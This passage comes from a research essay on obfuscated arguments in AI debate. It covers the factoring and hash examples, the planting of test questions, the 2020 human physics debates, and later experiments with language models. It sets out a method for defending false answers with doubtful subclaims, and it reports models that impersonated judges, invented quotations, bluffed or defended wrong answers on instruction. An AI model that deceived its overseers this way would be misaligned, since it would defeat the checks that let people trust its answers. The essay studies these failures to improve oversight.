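The second subclaim is "if *A*, then *F*", which in logic is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two subclaims is false. It is the implication if *A* is true, and *A* itself if *A* is false. To identify the false subclaim, the honest debater has to know whether *A* is true. The dishonest debater then defends each subclaim with a similar pair built from another uncertain statement. This gives four subclaims, each equally likely to be the only false one. After ten levels of splitting, there are 1,024 subclaims, and still only one is false.

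Anyone can refute the claim that 15 is prime by multiplying 3 by 5, but a debater who may only choose between the two subclaims it was broken into cannot use this factorization. So whether a debater can find a flaw depends on both the question and how it is broken down.

This construction threatens real debates less than factoring does. A debate has to end with a statement the judge can check, but the final subclaims here are still combinations of *A* and other statements that neither debater could settle. With factoring, the judge can check any single leaf by one division. Most judges would also question whether *A* is relevant to the number 15. If the rules let the honest debater present its own evidence, it would win immediately.

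### A model in which the AI may not know either

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, 2024) gives a mathematical model of easy questions with hard subclaims. The model has two oracles, *H*, which represents human judgment, and *D*, which represents what the AI system has learned. Each answers a question in one step with yes, no or "I don't know" (written ⊥). *D* can answer every question that *H* can, and some that *H* cannot.

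The formal model includes the assumption that a program consulting *H* alone can reproduce any answer of *D*, though it may need many more steps. This assumption is needed because the judge can only consult *H*. It means that everything the AI knows has a justification that people could follow, but the justification may be extremely long. For a quick rule of thumb that a language model learned from data, it could be as long as the entire data set.

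Recursion is meant to avoid writing all of this out. Suppose the AI completes a task in *t* steps, each step consults *D*, and justifying one of *D*'s answers to a human takes another *t* steps. A full justification then has $t^2$ steps. In the debate, Alice writes out her *t* steps, and Bob points to one he considers wrong. Alice then writes out the justification for that step alone, Bob points to an error in it, and the judge checks that single point by consulting *H* at most once. Alice has written 2*t* steps, so if *t* is 1,000, she has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With *k* levels of recursion, she writes about *kt* steps instead of $t^k$.

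This only works if *D* can produce the answers that Alice writes down. If *D* returns ⊥ at all *t* of her steps, Alice can still write "yes" or "no" at each one. If exactly one of her answers is wrong, Bob can't tell which, because he also has only *D* to check them with. To be sure of catching the error, he would need the justification for every step, which brings the complexity back to $t^2$.

In the factoring example, *D* returns ⊥ when someone asks whether a particular interval contains a factor, but Alice writes "no" anyway. So she is misrepresenting both where the factors are and what she knows, and Bob might be able to show that she is bluffing.

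### Planting a question to expose a bluff

Brown-Cohen and Irving propose that Bob test Alice on a similar subproblem whose answer he has planted. For factoring, it would go as follows:

1. Alice claims that a large number *N* is prime. She divides the possible factors into intervals and answers "no factor" for each one.
2. Bob picks two random primes, *p′* and *q′*, of about the same size as the factors of *N*, and multiplies them to get *y*. This takes very little time, and he knows the factors of *y* because he chose them.
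3. He shows *y* to a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate about *N*, and asks whether the interval containing *p′* has a factor of *y* in it.
4. If the copy gives a definite answer, Bob may continue the debate with this question instead of one of Alice's. If the copy has answered "no", it is now defending a false claim whose flaw Bob can find. He picks the part containing *p′* at every round, until the judge divides *y* by *p′* and gets a whole number.
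5. If the copy answers "I don't know", Bob has to go back and dispute one of Alice's original intervals.

In a small example, Bob might multiply 83 by 89 to get 7,387. If the copy says there is no factor between 44 and 85, Bob keeps choosing the part of the range containing 83. At the end, the judge divides 7,387 by 83 and gets 89. A copy that could tell which ranges contain factors would answer "yes", and Bob would gain nothing by switching questions.

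The method requires that Bob can generate a subproblem together with extra information, here the primes, that lets him answer it even though *D* cannot. It also requires that Alice cannot distinguish planted subproblems from those in real debates. If Bob chooses his primes by a slightly different process from the one that produced *N*, Alice may notice, admit ignorance about *y*, and go on bluffing about *N*. RSA-2048 would be a poor choice for this test because its digits have been public for decades, so a language model might recognise it and treat every other number as a likely plant.

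Planting would make the distribution of subclaims useful to the honest debater, because Bob doesn't have to solve Alice's subproblems if he can produce others that look the same. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that protocols might use the natural distribution that questions follow, such as that of the training data.

For a pull request, Bob could insert a bug into similar code and ask the copy whether that code is correct. He would know the answer, so the first condition is easy to meet. The second is more doubtful, because a bug inserted on purpose may look different from a programmer's accidental one, or from one that Alice has hidden.

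### Two puzzles that differ only in the target

Planting is not always possible, and Brown-Cohen and Irving show this with a cryptographic hash function. Such a function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a better way to get a chosen output than to try one input after another. Let *h* be a hash function that takes 2*n* bits and returns *n* bits, and let *x*, *w* and *y* each be *n* bits long. Here are two puzzles:

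$$\text{Given } x,\ \text{find } w \text{ such that } h(x,w)=00\ldots0.$$

$$\text{Given } x \text{ and } y,\ \text{find } w \text{ such that } h(x,w)=y.$$

Both are hard when *x* and *y* are random. To plant an instance of the all-zeros puzzle, Bob needs an *x* and a *w* that together hash to all zeros, so he would have to solve the kind of problem he wanted to test Alice on. He can choose *x* and *w* freely, but this hardly helps, since each pair he tries has a one in $2^n$ chance of working. For *n* = 128, he should expect to need about $3\times10^{38}$ tries.

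If the target *y* is part of the question, Bob can plant a solution in one step. He picks *x* and *w* at random, computes *y* = *h*(*x*, *w*), and reveals *x* and *y* but keeps *w* secret. His questions differ from random ones because they always have a solution, whereas only about 63% of random pairs (*x*, *y*) have one if *h* behaves like a random function. But to notice this, Alice would have to tell which pairs have solutions, which is infeasible.

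Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that Bob succeeds with the second puzzle because he can choose the output after the solution. People plant solutions in other hard problems in the same way. For satisfiability, Bob can first pick values for the variables and then decide which variables to negate so that those values make the formula true. To plant a clique, a set of points in a network that are all linked to one another, he picks the points and then adds the links between them. For an arbitrary problem, he can always choose an input and a solution and then compute the output, but the result also needs to look like the questions in real debates, and nobody has a general method for ensuring that.

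They also looked for a condition on μ that would make planting possible. Suppose each question asks whether some *w* passes a given check, and the question with the opposite check is about equally common. Bob can then pick any *w* and run the check. If *w* passes, he asks the original question; otherwise he asks the opposite one. Either way, he knows a solution to the question he asks.

This condition demands too much. One example is the question of whether a network has a path from one point to another that has length at most *k* and visits no point twice. The check measures the length of a proposed path, and the question is easy to answer. The opposite check accepts paths longer than *k*, and deciding whether such a path exists is NP-hard. A distribution that met the condition would therefore have to include questions that no realistic debater could answer.

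Planting also depends on cryptography. Like Professor Grouse, Bob needs hard problems whose solutions he already knows. He could not generate these in Pessiland, so he could not plant convincing test questions there for any hard family of subclaims. Alice could still find hard subclaims to obfuscate her argument.

The all-zeros puzzle is a counterexample to planting, but it is not an obfuscated argument. About 37% of the values of *x* have no solution, so a debater who claims there is none may well be telling the truth, and nobody can be certain of a flaw. Few people would ask a question that breaks down into such puzzles, either. Brown-Cohen and Irving's essay gives no better counterexample, but it invites readers to find a problem that splits naturally into hard subproblems for which planting fails.

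### When the opponent answers "I don't know"

A reader of the essay objected that Alice's copy could answer "I don't know". Even with no memory of the debate, it would notice that it doesn't know the factors of *y*, so it could behave differently from an Alice who does know the factors of *N*. Under the rules above, Bob would then have to return to Alice's original intervals, where he can only guess. A dishonest debater could pass every test by admitting ignorance about planted questions while claiming certainty about the real one.

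The reply was that the judge would need to know that the planted problems and the real one are of related difficulty. Then a debater who kept answering "I don't know" would be giving evidence that it doesn't know the real answer either. Suppose the copy gives this answer to 100 planted questions in a row. If it could answer even 3% of such questions, and always did when it could, the chance of this would be less than 5%. The judge could then treat Alice's confidence about *N* as a probable bluff, provided that *N* is no different from the planted numbers.

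However, an honest Alice might have a special reason to know about *N*. If she created it by multiplying two primes, she knows its factors but not those of numbers other people created. She would truthfully answer "I don't know" to all 100 test questions and still be right about *N*, so a judge who discounted her claims would be penalizing her for honesty. According to the reply, Brown-Cohen and Irving did not know how to state the required similarity in a plausibly useful way, but a different protocol had better properties. The protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the following year replaces planted questions with a probability that Bob assigns to each subclaim. Alice has to point out which probabilities are wrong and whether they are too high or too low.

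## How often could false answers to ordinary questions be defended in human debates?

The main evidence comes from human debates that OpenAI researchers ran in 2019 and 2020. Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published no figure for how often such arguments fooled a judge, and they had looked for questions on which debate ought to work but didn't. So the experiments are better evidence of whether people can obfuscate an argument on an ordinary subject than of how often it would happen.

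### How the debates worked

People who knew physics well played the AI systems. One honestly defended the correct answer, the other defended a clearly worse answer, and a judge who knew little physics chose between them. In the first phase, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in *Writeup* (2020), the target was for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The team had started with an easier test of whether judges did better with a debate than with a single explanation or no help, but dropped it because they wanted honest debaters to have a clear, systematic advantage.

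Several of the debaters also helped the researchers think through problems. The judges came from online labour platforms, and many read carelessly. The researchers later accepted only people who got all five questions right on a short critical-reasoning test and at least one wrong on an easy physics quiz. This gave them attentive judges who would still find the debate questions hard.

At first the debaters just wrote messages in turn, and this didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if an iceberg's density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a question of its own. The researchers added rules to stop tricks like this:

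- In each round, both debaters support their answers with a few short claims and object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and the final round decides the debate. In an early version, a debater had 250 characters for each round's argument.
- A debater who wants to choose the next claim pays a small part of its score. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is wins this back on reaching it, while a debater attacking a sound argument just keeps paying.
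- A debater can cross-examine a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. One dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice plus its air bubble in one place and only the ice in another. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only that far stood in for the copy.
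- Debaters state probabilities, and the score punishes overconfidence. If a claim is 98% likely to be true, a debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100, but it loses more in the other two than it gains in the 98.

None of these rules helps an honest debater who knows that an argument is wrong but doesn't know where the error is. The payment rule may even hurt this debater, because the debater can pay to choose a branch in every round and still end at a true claim.

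### Which questions they used

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader must work out what happens to the water level when the ice melts. The level stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and the meltwater, which weighs the same as the ice, fills the space the ice took up below the surface. The bubble makes no difference because air weighs almost nothing.

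Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that had no simple, decisive argument for the correct answer. They avoided formal mathematics because they were fairly confident that debate would work there. For one question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, videos showed the correct answer but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation for it. They tried to avoid questions of this type afterward.

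These choices could bias the results in either direction. The researchers left out questions with a simple, decisive argument, which are the easiest for an honest debater to win. But they also left out questions that only observation can settle, where an honest debater would have the least to say.

### Dishonest and honest trees side by side

Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated argument trees for three problems, about icebergs, a train on a circular track, and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the questions below a node are supposed to imply the dishonest answer at that node. Somewhere in the tree, either this implication fails or a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find this mistake without looking at every node, because at the early splits it was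 unclear which half contained it. A reader noticed that in the ball problem the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as would anyone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

For comparison, they drew parts of the trees for honest arguments. These already had about 30 nodes when less than half the tree was expanded. The honest tree for one iceberg problem had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf on only one branch. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on a particular node, because its author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia passages a debater could quote there. To fix this, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

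The largest disagreement in the leaves was between about 100% and 96%. A dishonest debater can do a lot with such small doubts. If 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is

$$0.96^{30}\approx 0.29.$$

The dishonest debater can therefore accept nearly everything the honest debater says and still conclude that the argument probably contains a mistake somewhere.

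The judge then has to decide whether one claim is certain or merely very likely. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right verdict. If the honest debater says 99.9% and the dishonest one says 96%, the honest debater scores higher on average only if the judge considers the claim at least 98.9% likely. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Few laypeople would be that sure of a statement about buoyancy after reading a few lines from each side.

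Dishonest debaters could use the same tactic in free-text debates. It was less clear how much it helped them there, since they could also be vague or misread their opponents on purpose.

### Why doubtful subclaims help a dishonest debater

Barnes and Christiano sketched a general method for building these arguments. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantive enough that, if it is false, assuming it would help support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure. It can do this without knowing whether its answer is true.

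Write *C* for the answer and *S* for a subclaim. The condition is

$$\Pr[S\mid C]\approx 1,\qquad \Pr[S\mid \text{not } C]\approx \tfrac12.$$

A subclaim like this is good evidence for *C*, so honest debaters would cite it too. A judge who confirmed one should double the odds that *C* is true, and a judge who confirmed ten independent ones should multiply the odds by 1,024. But in a debate, the judge accepts most of the ten without confirming them, only because the opponent chose to dispute something else.

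Suppose *C* is false. The opponent has to dispute either *S* or the step from *S* to *C*. If it disputes *S*, there is an even chance that *S* is true, in which case the dishonest debater is now defending a true claim. If it disputes the step, *S* goes unchallenged and the dishonest debater can assume it from then on. After ten independent subclaims have gone unchallenged in this way, the chance that none of them is false is

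$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{10}=\tfrac{1}{1024}\approx 0.1\%.$$

At this point both debaters can be 99.9% sure that the dishonest debater is relying on at least one false claim, and they should expect about five. Neither can say which ones, because each individual claim is still as likely to be true as false. A false answer should be easy to defend with several false claims to build on. If the opponent had disputed one of the ten claims instead, there would have been an even chance that the claim was false. But the dishonest debater would then have defended it with more subclaims of the same kind.

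### Where the method could fail

Barnes has since become less sure that this method works in general. In a June 2025 comment on the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, she wrote that the method might well fail for arbitrary claims under fairly weak assumptions about the structure of the debaters' knowledge.

One such assumption is that people who know the answer to a question usually also know a lot about the subclaims around it. The method needs subclaims that even an expert who is confident the answer is wrong can only guess at. Someone who understands why the water level stays the same can judge most statements about how much water the ice displaces. A debater could pick a more obscure subclaim, but the more obscure it is, the harder it will be to persuade a judge that it is relevant to ice cubes.

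Even partial knowledge helps the honest debater a lot if the debate is short. Suppose each claim splits into two and the honest debater can pick the false one 90% of the time. After ten splits, it will reach the flaw in 35% of debates, compared with 0.1% if it guesses each time. A dishonest debater who loses a third of the time does clearly worse than an honest one whose final claims are always true, so training could still reward the truth. After 50 splits, however, the honest debater would reach the flaw only 0.5% of the time.

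The subclaims also have to be independent. In physics, a single principle often determines whether many statements are true. In the extreme case, all ten subclaims are true or false together. Then there is a 50% chance that none is false, and if they are false, the honest debater will be right to dispute any of them.

### Weak obfuscation and the gap in factoring

Barnes had already raised a related doubt in 2024, when she suggested in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's essay that few questions may behave like factoring. She proposed testing this by trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing, to see whether something prevents it. If researchers could show that obfuscation is possible only in particular circumstances, and could recognise those circumstances, a judge would know when to be suspicious.

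Geoffrey Irving thinks weak obfuscated arguments are common (*All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*). An opponent with more resources can usually refute these arguments. For example, one debater might claim that a delivery route is the shortest possible when neither has had time to try many others. Irving suggests checking whether the answer changes depending on which debater has more resources.

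This doesn't work for factoring. In the debate about RSA-2048, doubling how much Bob can search saves him about one guess out of more than a thousand. Irving concludes that somebody would have to show that such wide gaps between nothing and a solution occur only with extra structure that a protocol can exploit, like the structure that lets Bob plant test numbers.

The physics examples are probably weak obfuscation in Irving's sense. If people have written out a whole tree, an opponent with more time can check it node by node. But each further level of two-way splits requires only one more round from the dishonest debater and doubles the number of claims the opponent would have to search. Twenty levels give more than a million leaves. Whether weak obfuscation can become extreme therefore depends on whether a debater can keep finding relevant subclaims that an expert cannot judge. The 2020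 experiments did not test this at such depths.

### How far the physics results reach

Barnes and Christiano published obfuscated trees for three questions and did not say how many they had studied. The three were not a random sample of the questions people ask AI systems, or even of physics questions. The team ran debates, tried harder to break the rules whenever the debates worked, and studied whatever failed, which is a sensible way to find problems but doesn't show how often they occur. Even if the three questions had been a random sample, success in defending false answers to all of them would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share of such questions as low as 37%.

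The team didn't test the arguments very thoroughly either. Barnes told Filan that they had come up with a number of them, "eyeballed" them, and judged that a person could get good at this with practice. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had done so systematically. The reader was also told that people may not be naturally good at a strategy that AI models could use, so the human results might understate the problem.

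Results from mechanics may not carry over to other fields. Barnes said that an argument about mechanics can look fishy to her because reasoning about energy is usually simpler than reasoning about forces. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. A debater who knows the field might recognise an obfuscated argument because it feels messy, but a dishonest debater can call an honest argument messy too.

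The honest debaters may also have played badly. In her 2025 comment, Barnes wrote that they could perhaps have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. An argument is stable if small errors in its parts cannot easily overturn the conclusion. In the ice-cube problem, a debater could add an argument that doesn't use the amount of water the ice displaces. In a straight-sided glass, the water presses on the bottom with a force equal to the weight of everything in the glass. Melting doesn't change that weight, so the pressure on the bottom stays the same, and so does the depth of the water. A judge who doubts the displacement argument can still accept this one, so the dishonest debater has to cast doubt on both arguments.

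### Do true answers usually have short arguments?

Barnes gave another reason the problem might be rare. For anything the debaters know, there may usually be an honest argument that is compact and stable enough to win. If so, a judge could reject long, fragile arguments without losing many true answers, and obfuscated arguments would matter much less.

Barnes thought it was easy to find exceptions, and mentioned one from Paul Christiano's essay *unsupervised translation as a safety problem*. In this example, a language model is trained on plenty of English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but on no text that pairs the two. It becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it has learned what Klingon words mean. Two copies of the model then debate whether "qapla" means "great success" or "minor success" in front of a judge who knows no Klingon.

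The debaters have no obvious way to split this disagreement into simpler ones. They could cite passages that contain the word, but each passage is weak evidence. If a typical passage favoured the right meaning by odds of only 1.05 to 1, it would take about 60 independent passages to reach odds of 20 to 1. To interpret each passage, the debaters would also have to agree on what its other words mean, which may be no easier than the original question. And the model probably can't list the passages it learned from, just as Spanish speakers can't list the conversations where they learned a word.

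One reader proposed that each debater write a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would then pick a random Klingon passage and decide which dictionary helps more in understanding it. The reply was that running many debates of this kind would probably cost too much, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, so a person translating from Spanish with only a dictionary does a mediocre job.

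It is less clear whether a dishonest debater could take advantage of this. In her 2024 comment, Barnes suspected that even in translation a lie might soon lead to a contradiction. A debater who insists that a word means "minor success" has to make that meaning fit wherever the word appears, including in passages about famous victories. So even without a short argument for the right translation, the honest debater may be able to show that the wrong one leads to absurd results. Barnes said that cases like translation might be fairly rare, but gave no estimate.

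She also described a hope that doesn't depend on the problem being rare. A protocol might be able to tell whether the debaters would know where the flaw was if an argument had one. They would know for the proof that a primality test works, because they can quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they wouldn't for the factoring argument. If a judge could detect this difference, it could trust some long and fragile arguments.

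To find out how common the problem is, researchers would need experiments designed to detect it. Another researcher in the 2025 discussion said that most experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to test whether judges reach the right answer with very high reliability, because a study that only looks for a statistically significant improvement needs many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap, shallow ones.

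One researcher suggested debating questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct but uses unusual techniques, so checking the proof for errors doesn't help. The honest debater has to argue from a sense of which proof a textbook author would naturally choose. The researcher thought such debates would show how often stable arguments can be found, but could not say what independent lines of evidence would look like for such a question.

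## What do experiments with language models show about how often this happens?

Language models can debate far more questions than people can, but apparently nobody has used them to measure how often an obfuscated argument wins. Most published debates between models use questions on which the honest side can find the flaw quickly, or rules under which arguments never branch. The closest evidence comes from experiments that test whether a model that knows a solution is wrong can also find the error. On hard physics problems, models given the correct answer identified the first false step in only 38% of flawed solutions.

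### Why reading questions barely test for obfuscation

Many debate experiments in 2023 and 2024 used questions about short stories. Two debaters who have read the story argue for different answers, and the judge sees only the parts of the story that they quote. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also uses this set-up. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for an answer that may be wrong.

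Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported gains with language models as debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe another 2024 study in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. It covered tasks such as mathematics and code, where the judge can see the whole problem, and found smaller gains. The comparison with consultancy, in which a lone debater argues to the judge, may also have overstated the benefit of debate. Julian Michael says in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that one study's AI judge believed the lone debater about 90% of the time.

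In these reading debates, only the debaters have the evidence. If a dishonest debater claims that a captain sank his own ship, the honest debater can search the story's few hundred sentences and quote the one about the storm. An obfuscated argument requires a search too long for either debater, and a short story is never long enough for that. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the gain came from giving the judge missing evidence.

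The debate format can also prevent the problem. In debates described in a progress update from Anthropic (2023), the judge assessed the whole argument as one continuous dialogue rather than a tree of subclaims, so the honest debater never had to choose a single branch to decide the result. Anthropic expected this to make debates less brittle but some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve.

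Even with suitable questions, a typical study could easily miss the problem, which was the complaint in the 2025 discussion. If judges are right in 85 of 100 debates, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so nobody could tell a five-point drop caused by obfuscation from chance variation. The 15 errors would also include any caused by careless reading. Barnes's standard of very high reliability would make the problem easier to detect. If judges normally made one error per 100 debates, six errors would be a clear warning, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

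### Debates over code, logic and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues tested debates in which the judge sees everything. One model proposes an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with five pairings of debater and judge. In three pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights recognising right answers and recognising wrong answers equally. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted also fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

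The other two pairings showed no gain, and in those the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That is a different failure from obfuscation, in which the critic can detect that the answer is wrong. The tasks also suit an honest critic. To refute a program, it only has to give an input on which the program fails, which the judge can check. It doesn't need to find the bug, just as a primality test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors.

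Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried in 2026 to predict what training would do to debaters. For each of 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and logic puzzles, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 a question. It then studied what happens as debaters increasingly pick the arguments the judge likes best. On the programming questions, as this selection increased, a proposer without a critic won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, and picking the strongest critiques made almost no further difference.

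The group also noticed a mild form of the location problem. To save money, it ran the critics without private reasoning, so they started listing flaws immediately. A critic would often raise several supposed flaws and retract them before finding a real one, by which time the judge had good reason to distrust the critic. Letting critics reason privately first would probably fix much of this. The group has left for future work protocols that recursively split a question into subclaims, where the location problem should be worst.

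Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model through debate on competition mathematics. Their work bears on the premise that training leads debaters to obfuscate. A solver trained alone against a weaker AI judge learned to insert text impersonating the judge or a critic, and was doing so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. When a critic was trained alongside the solver, the impersonation disappeared, and the solver's accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher, at roughly 75%.

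When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic also learned to deceive it, routinely inventing quotations from the solution that the judge often believed. None of these tactics is obfuscation, but the debates gave a solver little opportunity or need to build a branching argument. They had only two or three turns, the critic could write at most 150 words, and bluffing was easier.

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave the critic the correct labels during training. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but made only slow progress when its task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. Obfuscated arguments would produce the same gap between the critic's accuracy and its ability to convince the judge, so an experiment that looks for them has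 to rule out a bad judge first.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) come closest to measuring how often deliberate deception succeeds. They told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions, while a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, questioned it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer 12 times. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer 18 times, or 9%. Given sampling error alone, that figure is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 14%.

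The 9% success rate on a fixed set of questions does not measure how often obfuscated arguments would succeed in a debate. No honest debater of Sonnet's strength took part, and one might have exposed many of the 18 successful answers. Sonnet was also not trained to deceive, and such training could have raised the rate. On much harder questions, the same Haiku model accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, although nobody had told Sonnet to deceive. When questions are too hard for the judge, it accepts ordinary mistakes so often that an experimenter would struggle to detect any extra effect of obfuscation.

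Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their prover–estimator protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, but their paper is theoretical, and no one seems to have published a trial of the protocol with language models.

### Knowing that a solution is wrong but not where

*FaithSieve* (2026) distinguishes two measures of proof checking. Binary accuracy is how often a system correctly says whether a proof is valid. Exact accuracy also requires the system to name the first wrong step of an invalid proof. A model with high binary accuracy and low exact accuracy would be in much the same position as the honest debater in the factoring example.

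Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured both abilities on 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Three leading models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and 107 of the solutions contained an error that the model had made on its own. Eight models, from weak to very strong, then looked for the first false step, with and without the correct final answer. One of the eight had also written some of the solutions.

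When given the correct answer, the eight models flagged an average of 84% of the flawed solutions as wrong, but identified the step containing the error in only 38%. A program that only compared the final answer with the correct one would distinguish flawed solutions from sound ones better than the average model did, even though it could not locate errors.

Some of these misses matter more than others in a debate, because a debater only needs to find a false step that the dishonest side cannot defend, which need not be the first one. The table shows where the models put the error and what would probably follow in a debate.

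| Where the model placed the error | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer | Likely result for an honest debater |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first false step | 26% | 38% | It disputes a false claim and can win. |
| After it | 21% | 35% | It may still win, because later steps often inherit the mistake. |
| Before it | 15% | 11% | It disputes a true claim and loses. |
| Nowhere | 38% | 17% | It has nothing to dispute. |

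So when given the correct answer, the average model could have led a judge to a real error in 38% to 73% of the flawed solutions. The true figure depends on how many of the later steps were themselves false, which the study did not label. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a benchmark, Hard2Verify, that would settle this for competition mathematics. It has 200 model-written proofs for 80 problems and a correctness label on every step, so a model can get credit for finding any false step.

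The physics figures may also be too pessimistic, because the experts often disagreed about which step contained the error. In a pilot, pairs of physicists agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Yeadon and colleagues separately analyzed 19 solutions for which the human experts and AI annotators all picked the step given in the final label. On those, the models that had the correct answer found that step 63% of the time.

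The models' responses to false information are more worrying. The researchers told seven models that a solution's wrong final answer was correct. In 98 of the 177 cases where a model had previously identified the exact step containing the error, it now labelled the solution correct. The researchers also gave the models sound solutions along with a wrong answer presented as the correct one. The models then reported errors in far more of these solutions, and 83% of the new reports pointed to a step in the middle of the reasoning. Models often seem to use the final answer to determine whether there must be an error, then pick a step to blame. An honest debater that did this would keep disputing true subclaims, and would look like a bluffer to the judge.

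Knowing the right argument may not help much in finding the flaw either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggle to locate the first mistake in a student's solution even when they can see a reference solution. They did much better with a corrected version of the student's own work, which follows the same approach. This fits Barnes and Christiano's worry that a model's knowledge may be structured differently from its opponent's argument. A dishonest debater can choose an unusual approach, and the honest debater won't have a corrected version to compare it with.

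The layout of the argument matters too. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, told eight models that their own answers were wrong and asked for the first wrong step. Depending on the model, the models picked a point at or before the first error in 36% to 90% of cases when the solution was split into separate steps, and in 17% to 67% when it was continuous text. Larger models were more precise. Debate forces arguments into separate claims, so it should give the honest side some of this benefit. But the study counted blaming a correct step before the error as a success, and it took its reference labels from a vote among three AI models.

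All of these solutions are short. The physics solutions with wrong answers had a median of about 12 steps, few enough for a model to examine every one, so most of the failures must come from misjudging individual steps. The factoring argument, by contrast, has far too many leaves to check, even for a debater who can judge any single leaf perfectly. A long argument written by a dishonest debater could combine both difficulties. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives limited evidence about the effect of unfamiliar material. A language model found the errors in eight of ten invalid research-level proofs. The two it missed presented false claims about mathematics it didn't know in a rigorous-looking format.

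### Training a critic to point at real flaws

Critics may be weak at locating errors partly because of how developers train them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's problems and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They based its reward on how close its score was to an expert's. They point out that a verifier trained this way can earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

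They therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws on the list exist and justify the score. It learned from examples of criticism that experts had graded. The verifier's reward was then its score accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing flaws lowered its reward even when the score was right. By the meta-verifier's own grading, the average quality of the criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Before this training, the verifier could apparently tell good proofs from bad ones without always giving a valid reason, and the training corrected much of this problem.

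This is encouraging for debate, because checking an alleged flaw is easier than finding one, but somebody still has to find the flaw. In later rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs automatically by running the verifier many times. If none of the runs identified a flaw that survived checking, the proof received the top score. An obfuscated proof would therefore receive the top score too. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, which suggests that such proofs were rare among their competition problems. But the model writing the proofs was rewarded for identifying its own errors as well as for high scores, and nobody had trained a rival model to hide errors.

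### What a dataset of obfuscatable questions would show

In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute asks researchers to build a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. Researchers could use it to test whether a new protocol helps, or whether judges can learn to recognise the arguments.

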